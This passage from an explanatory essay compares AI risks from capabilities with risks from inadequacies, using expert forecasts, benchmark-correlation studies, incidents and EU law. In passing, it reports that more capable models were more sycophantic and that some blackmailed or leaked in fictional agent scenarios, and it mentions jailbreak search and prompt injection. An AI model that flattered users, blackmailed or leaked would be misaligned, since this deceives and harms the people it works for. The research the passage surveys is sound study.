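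MIT also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the results may not carry over to new cases. Ten incidents are too few to measure agreement precisely. If two raters chose the same subdomain for eight of them, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. MIT plans a larger study and suggests that a model could score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one, which would suit incidents that belong under both capability and inadequacy.

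### What experts expect by 2030

Saeri and colleagues collected forecasts from their 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from large companies, government policymakers, university researchers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

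For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely the risk was to cause each level between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* reproduces the question they were asked. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, while in the other scenario they take pragmatic and cost-effective measures.

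A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy. The experts gave these average estimates for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
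| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% | 5 to 10% |

Lack of capability or robustness was not among the five risks with the highest mean severity, so its mean was no higher than 3.44. The experts still gave it more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, as they did every risk. With pragmatic measures, they put the chance between 5% and 10%. The gap between risks from AI capabilities and risks from AI inadequacies is therefore far smaller in the experts' forecasts than in the incident counts.

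False information is on the list even though its definition covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, which mostly result from inadequacies. Some experts may have read the label more broadly, since one wrote that this risk was "already in effect with deepfakes", which people usually make on purpose. The experts' ratings may therefore cover both mistakes and skilful deception.

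Mean severity also hides part of the difference. If pₖ is the probability of harm at level k, then

mean severity = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅.

A risk certain to reach level 4 has a mean severity of 4, and so does a risk with equal chances of reaching levels 3 and 5, but only the second could cause a catastrophe. Each step on the scale counts equally in the mean, although level 3 means between 1 and 99 deaths and level 5 means more than a million. False information can therefore come within 0.05 points of dangerous capabilities on mean severity with little more than half the chance of catastrophe.

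### How to read one in five

The 21.5% is an average of the experts' opinions, and the interval from 16.9% to 26.4% expresses uncertainty about that average, not how widely the experts disagreed. If half of them had said 1% and the other half 42%, the average would also be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts diverged sharply on the chance of catastrophe and disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities.

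The order of the top risks is also uncertain. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks differ by half a percentage point, and their intervals overlap almost completely. The two risks cover some of the same events, so their percentages can't be added.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates as if they were independent, since they did not ask the experts for a joint probability and the risks are likely to be correlated. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

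Press coverage can make the forecast sound more specific than it is. The experts estimated the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) instead gave a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions. In the forecast, a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year.

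The estimates may be too high, for several reasons. The experts specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they claimed to know about. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though the tournaments used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

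When all 272 experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, dangerous capabilities tied for fourth place. About 22% chose them, compared with 27% for weapons and cyberattacks and the 12.5% expected for each risk if choices were random. This result includes people who claimed no special knowledge of dangerous capabilities, so specialists' concern for their own subject may affect it less. The experts answered in 2025, before the Hugging Face incident and the strongest cyber results of 2026, so some might give higher estimates now.

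### Frequent failures and rare catastrophes

Unlike the incident counts, which measure how often things have gone wrong, the forecasts estimate how badly they might go wrong. Suppose unreliable AI systems kill 100 people a year in separate accidents for five years, or 500 people in total. A single event that would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening in those five years has an expected toll of 1,000. Someone could therefore think the experts had overestimated the danger more than two-hundredfold and still consider the rare event the greater risk.

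The argument depends on the 0.1% figure, which can't be derived from incident records. At a constant rate, a 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year, so even if the experts are right, any given year has about a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the experts are right and that there is no risk at all should lower her confidence in the experts from 50% to only about 49% after one quiet year. The absence of a catastrophe so far is slightly reassuring, but it can't settle the dispute.

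Experts may fear capabilities more because the two kinds of harm spread differently. Faulty systems usually fail wherever they meet difficult conditions, while an attacker can choose the most valuable target and try repeatedly. Failures can still be large, though, because thousands of cars or hospitals may use the same software and so share the same flaw. One expert on the panel thought a catastrophe was possible if fragile AI became part of critical infrastructure or defence systems without a backup.

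The experts' comments on responsibility also reflect this difference. One said that the organisation deploying a system is primarily responsible for giving it a suitable task, although developers should explain its limits and make it more robust to unusual inputs. Another, commenting on dangerous capabilities, placed the main responsibility on the developers of specialised biology models. An unreliable program does little harm if nobody gives it important work, but a company that releases a dangerous model may have no control over who uses it.

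### The claim that AI does not work

Some researchers distrust warnings about dangerous capabilities because companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called criticism that depends on the hype it attacks "criti-hype". He complained that critics accept sellers' claims about what a technology can do and present the results as frightening. For example, if a company says its software can read job applicants' emotions, a critic may warn that employers will soon know what everyone feels. If the software is no better than guesswork, the critic has repeated a false claim and helped to advertise the product.

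Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her colleagues made a related argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* in 2022. They objected that discussions of AI ethics and policy often assume that a system works and ask only whether its use is fair or acceptable. An applicant whom a hiring program rejects has a more basic complaint if the program can't identify good employees. Raji and colleagues divided failures into four classes, illustrated here with other examples:

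| Class | Types of failure | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually or practically impossible | Judging from a portrait whether someone is a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features | Uber's test car discarding a pedestrian's earlier positions |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness, failure under attack, unanticipated interactions | A car's cameras performing badly in glare |
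| Communication failures | Falsified, overstated or misrepresented capabilities | A vendor advertising an accuracy its product never reached |

All four can leave a customer with a product that doesn't do what she needs, but they call for different responses. An engineer may be able to fix a bad design, but more data won't make a conceptually impossible task possible. In a communication failure, the software might be adequate for some modest purpose, but the seller claimed it could do more. Subdomain 7.3 covers poor performance, but it doesn't distinguish a product that falls short of a sensible goal from one whose goal was never sensible.

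Both arguments were made before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and better evidence for some capabilities has appeared since. Warnings that AI can carry out cyberattacks, for example, no longer have to rely on claims by the companies that sell it. AISI, which does not sell models, observed Claude Mythos Preview take over a simulated corporate network, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company.

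This reply works only for demonstrated capabilities. Hong and colleagues, for example, found no significant benefit for novices on the main measure of their laboratory trial, so claims about novices and bioweapons still rest on less direct evidence. Success in one area also doesn't refute the critique of functionality in another. A model may be very good at finding security holes while a different company's hiring software is worthless. Vinsel's advice to check whether a product works before worrying about its power is still good, provided that people accept the evidence when the product does work.

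### Present harms and irreversible ones

These arguments became part of a wider dispute between researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms from systems already in use, and researchers in AI safety, who focus more on catastrophes and loss of control. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that the letter emphasised hypothetical dangers and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers.

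Two experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues gave reasonable but different grounds for the risks they chose. One chose risks that were "already materialising", including biased medical triage, fraud with cloned voices and election misinformation, because these did not depend on speculative breakthroughs. The other left out some highly probable harms, such as privacy breaches, expecting safeguards to reduce them, and chose risks that might be irreversible, including dangerous capabilities. They disagreed less about the facts than about whether certainty or irreversibility should decide which harms get priority.

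The ethics and safety communities are each concerned with both AI capabilities and AI inadequacies. Ethics researchers also object to surveillance systems that work, and safety researchers have long studied robots that cope badly with unfamiliar conditions. Many people work on both kinds of risk. On average, the experts in the Delphi study claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, although a panel recruited to assess AI risks in general may have unusually broad expertise.

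### Facial recognition

Facial recognition harms people both when it fails and when it works. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's security video. Human mistakes made the software's error worse, because a security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs.

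A search of a large database will produce false matches even if the software is very accurate. The expected number is N × f, where N is the number of innocent people in the database and f is the chance that the software wrongly matches any one of them. With ten million innocent people and a false match rate of one in a million, a search will produce ten innocent suspects on average. If it also finds the culprit, 10 of the 11 matches are wrong. If the false match rate were ten times lower, the search would still produce one innocent suspect on average alongside the culprit, so a match without other evidence would not justify an arrest.

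Errors may also fall unevenly on different groups. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate among the programs was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The program that identified Williams did a different task, but the results showed that good average accuracy can hide very poor performance for some people. The MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for unequal performance across groups (1.3), as well as the more general 7.3.

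Better accuracy would meet these objections but not the objection to surveillance, which MIT puts under 4.1. Suppose a government films 100,000 protesters and its software correctly identifies 60% of them. Raising that to 99% would expose another 39,000 people to reprisals. A group whose faces the software recognises badly might have some protection, which it would lose if the software became equally accurate for everyone.

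An operator may sometimes want a model's inadequacy. One of Saeri and colleagues' experts cited the treatment of Uyghurs as an example of intentional discrimination with AI, and argued that a government could deliberately adopt a model with a known bias against them. That government would have a reason to choose the model because of a bias that an engineer might report as a failure.

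## What the classification changes in remedies, tests and law

The distinction between capabilities and inadequacies matters in practice mainly because the two can call for opposite remedies. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safetywashing* that more capable AI systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. Improving a model therefore tends to reduce its inadequacies but increase its dangerous capabilities.

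Misclassifying a risk can lead to a remedy that increases the danger or fails to reduce it. Suppose a chatbot gives a would-be terrorist a laboratory protocol with a mistake in it. An engineer who records this as an accuracy problem might add microbiology to the training data, and the next protocol might work. The opposite error would be to treat a car's failure to recognise pedestrians as a dangerous capability and sell the car only to vetted customers, which would not correct the failure.

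### Matching measures to risk sources

According to Gipiškis and colleagues, poor training data and imperfect training signals make AI failures worse, so the natural remedies are better data and further training. Operators can also limit where they use a system. For misuse, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest acceptable-use policies, identity checks on customers of riskier models, and gradual release. Developers can also filter a model's answers and protect its files, since a thief could run a stolen model without the filters.

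| Measure | Effect on missed pedestrians | Effect on weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and more training | Fewer misses | Possibly better designs |
| Limits on use | Fewer difficult conditions | Fewer dangerous uses, if the developer can enforce the limits |
| Fewer external tools | Little | The model can do less by itself |
| Identity checks on customers | Little | Fewer malicious users |
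| Filters and refusals | Little | Fewer dangerous answers |
| Protection against theft | Little | Safeguards stay in place |

Only the first measure reduces one risk while increasing the other. The others mostly reduce one risk and leave the other unchanged, so choosing them by mistake wastes effort but doesn't add to the danger. But AI companies spend much of their time on the first measure.

A single product can have both problems. Suppose a chatbot receives N honest chemistry questions and M malicious ones a year, and can answer a share p of them correctly. Each honest user who gets no right answer suffers harm h, and each malicious user who gets one does harm H. The expected harm is

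N(1 − p)h + MpH.

Raising p shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, so a better model reduces the total only if Nh is greater than MH. For example, take a million honest questions with $1 of harm per failure, and 20 malicious questions with $100,000 of harm per success. Then Nh is $1 million and MH is $2 million, and improving the model does more harm than good. The result changes if the developer adds a filter that blocks 95% of the malicious questions and, by mistake, 2% of the honest ones:

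| | Model answers 80% correctly | Model answers 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $1,800,000 | $1,900,000 |
| With filter | $296,000 | $208,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show that a developer can use both remedies. In this example, the better model is worth having only because of the filter. The filter also creates a new inadequacy by rejecting 20,000 honest questions.

Neither kind of remedy works well for propensities. If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose under pressure from a seller, restricting access to it would also keep out patients. Its developers need to change how it behaves under pressure.

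### Comparing safety scores with capability

Whether better models reduce a particular risk is partly a question of measurement. Ren and colleagues, whose lead author also led the later MASK study of honesty, tested many safety benchmarks for this purpose. They wanted to expose "safetywashing", in which someone presents a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

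1. They collect the models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks in a table B, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates because its scores are more spread out.
2. They use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
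3. They orient each safety benchmark so that a higher score is safer, then calculate its rank correlation with the capability scores.

The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects from mathematics to medicine. One component accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, so a model that scored well on one benchmark usually scored well on the others.

The rank correlation is Spearman's. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

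ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If five models rank the same on both measures, except that the second and third swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the order is completely reversed, ρ is −1. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
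|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
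| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

A strong positive correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capabilities suggests that the problem it measures will shrink as models improve, even if nobody works on it. It also lets a company train a larger model, report a higher score and claim to have made AI safer. Ren and colleagues think safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist in larger models. About half the benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capabilities.

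A weak correlation suggests that general progress will neither reduce nor worsen the problem much, so it needs separate work. The weak correlation doesn't show that the benchmark is any good, since random scores would also correlate weakly.

A strong negative correlation means that the problem has been getting worse. For weapons knowledge this is true almost by definition, because a model's safety score falls as it answers more exam questions correctly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not help to design a weapon. The result for sycophancy is more informative, because the more capable models flattered users more even though flattery is not a skill that threatens mass harm.

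Better models reduce some inadequacies but not others, so the sign of the correlation does not always match the label. Gipiškis and colleagues list poor resistance to attack among inadequacies, which suggests that better models should be more resistant. They were on ANLI, a set of questions written to fool earlier models (0.82), but the correlation was negative on TAP, which uses one language model to search for jailbreaks of another (−0.43). Similarly, more accurate vision models did much better on naturally difficult photographs (0.98) but tended to do worse when an attacker calculated tiny changes to an image (−0.42).

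Even the choice of formula matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in an answer and a is the share of such answers that are right, the score is the average of

(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

The first part of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time gets a score of 0.09, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a much better (lower) score. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy among chat models, but only 0.20 for the calibration error alone.

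### How far to trust the correlations

A correlation across models does not prove that capability caused the change in safety. The companies with the best models may also spend the most on safety training, which could make capability look more helpful than it is. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. That range assumes the models are independent, and it is probably too narrow because many came from the same few developers.

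The relationship between a problem and model size can change over time. In 2021, TruthfulQA results supported classifying misconceptions as a problem that grows with model size, but by 2024 they no longer did.

Results can also depend on which models researchers choose. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety tests for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were safe. Across the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. The correlation between this share and scores on AgentHarm, a test of compliance with harmful tasks, went from −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, to 0.02 with 18.

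The choice of metric made a comparable difference. On the same 20 models, a score that gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model finds. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of 21 real models.

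Despite these problems, Wang and colleagues found signs of the two opposing trends. Models with more general knowledge did better at customer service tasks (0.60) but were less likely to avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The groups of models were small and dated from 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios are a poor guide to how often models would blackmail or leak in real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

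The largest follow-up is Desai, Truong and colleagues' *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which used 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which it later excluded. Its results partly support Ren and colleagues. On benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the models' rankings were more closely related to their rankings on capability tests than to their rankings on other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was strongly negative.

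BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ is also often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning, see its BBQ score rise and wrongly believe that the model had become less biased.

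Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format affected the results more than its subject did. Scores on tests graded by a language model tended to correlate with one another, whatever the tests were supposed to measure. Some of the correlations in *Safetywashing* may therefore reflect a shared format. For example, it used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and many of its capability tests were also multiple-choice.

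A safety test can be useful even if its results correlate strongly with capability. A hospital needs to know how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose, and a lower rate helps patients just as much whether it came from safety research or from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues' method is better suited to deciding which research to fund than to deciding whether a product is safe to use.

### Two sets of duties in the EU AI Act

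Two main parts of the EU's AI Act roughly match the split between capabilities and inadequacies, though the Act doesn't divide its rules that way. Article 15 deals mostly with inadequacies in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having backups.

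Article 51 of the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

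Article 15 applies to systems because of what people use them for, while Article 51 applies to models because of what they can do, whatever their use. This matches the difference between inadequacies, which exist only relative to a purpose, and capabilities, which exist whether or not anyone wants them. Cybersecurity under Article 15 mainly means preventing attackers from making a system fail, for example by tampering with its training data, while under Article 55 it also means preventing them from stealing a working model. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55.

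The two sets of duties also apply at different times. A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley gives the new schedule:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Articles 51 and 55 | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
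| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

For now, the Act therefore regulates powerful models more fully than unreliable ones. This is because of delays, not because lawmakers decided that capabilities were more urgent. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance.

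Even in 2028, Article 15 of the AI Act will not directly cover a self-driving car's failure to detect a pedestrian, because cars fall mainly under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. The Act has rules for a program that ranks job applicants but few for one that drives. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group of exceptions as cars.

### Defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is closer to the idea of an inadequacy. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what happens if it keeps learning after it is sold, and whether it meets safety requirements. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

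A car that hits a pedestrian because its software discarded her earlier positions would probably be defective. Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It must also presume one if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and the technology's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. This should help victims when nobody can say exactly why a neural network failed.

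A product is defective if it falls short of what people can expect, so the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make it defective. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. By contrast, under the avoidability test that Floridi and colleagues propose for misfunction, a comparable product without the side effect would be strong evidence of a fault.

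A dangerous capability is harder to treat as a defect. A kitchen knife is not defective just because it can kill. If a chatbot helps someone make a poison, the victim's family would have to argue that its safeguards were defective because the public was entitled to expect it to refuse. If a court agreed, the developer could not reduce what it owed the family merely because the poisoner was also to blame.

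It is least clear how the directive applies to false statements. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, giving the content of e-books as an example. A court could treat a wrongly stated drug dose as information or as a software malfunction. In either case, the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not damage to reputation.

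### Libel and deepfakes

People whose reputations suffer from a chatbot's mistakes have to rely on other laws, such as defamation. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the answer named Mark Walters, an American radio host, as someone accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

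- No reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, because of the warnings he had seen and what he already knew.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- He had not suffered any damage for which he could recover money.

The second ground is the most relevant here. Walters argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up falsehoods about people. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent errors, which is strict liability, not negligence. An inadequacy alone was not enough to make OpenAI liable. The new EU directive takes the opposite approach to physical injuries, requiring a defect but no fault.

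Other cases have differed on the points that defeated Walters. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and continued to do so after he complained. A company that has received a complaint can hardly say it did not know about the error. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, so the court never ruled on this argument. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an AI search summary that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says it lost customers as a result, while Walters could show no loss.

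Courts elsewhere may also give warnings less weight. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding. Such an order covers one statement, which the company might be able to block with a filter, and does not improve the model's general accuracy.

Laws on deepfakes address harm from something AI systems do well. The AI Act requires deepfakes to be disclosed because the images look real, and better image generators make the problem worse. The new ban on non-consensual sexual images followed an outcry over pictures Grok produced, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*.

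According to Cooley, the ban covers developers if their system's purpose is to make such images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A business that uses someone else's system violates the ban only if it uses the system to make such images.

In the second situation, the generator can make the images (a capability) and its safeguards fail to stop it (an inadequacy). The developer can comply by removing the capability or fixing the safeguards. This rule is sensible because an image generator that can draw people has many legitimate uses, and because lawmakers don't have to decide whether the model or the filter is the real problem.

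### Does anyone need the distinction?

Gipiškis and colleagues hold that a list of risk sources needs to be complete more than it needs to be well organised, which is one reason to doubt that the classification matters. A company with a badly sorted list is safer than one whose list leaves out bioweapons. But they also require the organisation to be "useful for effective implementation of risk assessment and management measures", and they say that their dimensions make it easier to think of such measures. Even if a complete list included "false statements", an engineer would still have to find out whether a model lacked the correct information or concealed it before choosing a remedy.

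Hoffmann concludes from her study of incidents and its six mechanisms of harm that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly with model capabilities". Many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. She criticises policies that use computing power to predict harm, because they neglect the careless design and use of weaker systems.

Her criticism would be decisive against a law that consisted only of Article 51, but it doesn't count against separating capabilities from inadequacies. If better models cause fewer accidents and enable more misuse, the two trends will partly cancel out, and total harm may hardly depend on capability. In the chemistry example, this happens when Nh and MH are about equal. Researchers would have to sort the incidents by capability and inadequacy to find out whether a weak overall correlation results from two strong opposite ones. A simpler possible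 explanation for the weak correlation is that simple systems are more widely used and have had more time to go wrong.

Hoffmann's own remedies depend on how a harm came about. Security practices can reduce misuse and attacks, but they don't help when a working system causes harm because of where someone uses it. Nor will performance standards, which can reduce AI failures, make a bored driver watch the road. A company therefore needs to know more than whether it faces a capability or an inadequacy to choose a remedy.

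A third possibility is to score the relevance of every category instead of choosing a single label, as MIT suggests for its incident reports. The break-in at Hugging Face would score highly for both dangerous capabilities and failed containment, and engineers could then apply a remedy to each. This works well for mixed cases as long as nobody averages the scores into one number, which would bring back the original problem.

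But a relevance score measures how well a category describes an incident, not what a better model would have done. Sycophancy might score low for both dangerous capability and lack of skill, although it got worse as the models tested in *Safetywashing* improved. Prompt injection might score high as a lack of robustness, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the next model would resist it. Reviewers could separately record in each entry whether a more capable model would make the harm more or less likely. They would often have to guess, and as TruthfulQA shows, they might have to change their answer a few years later.
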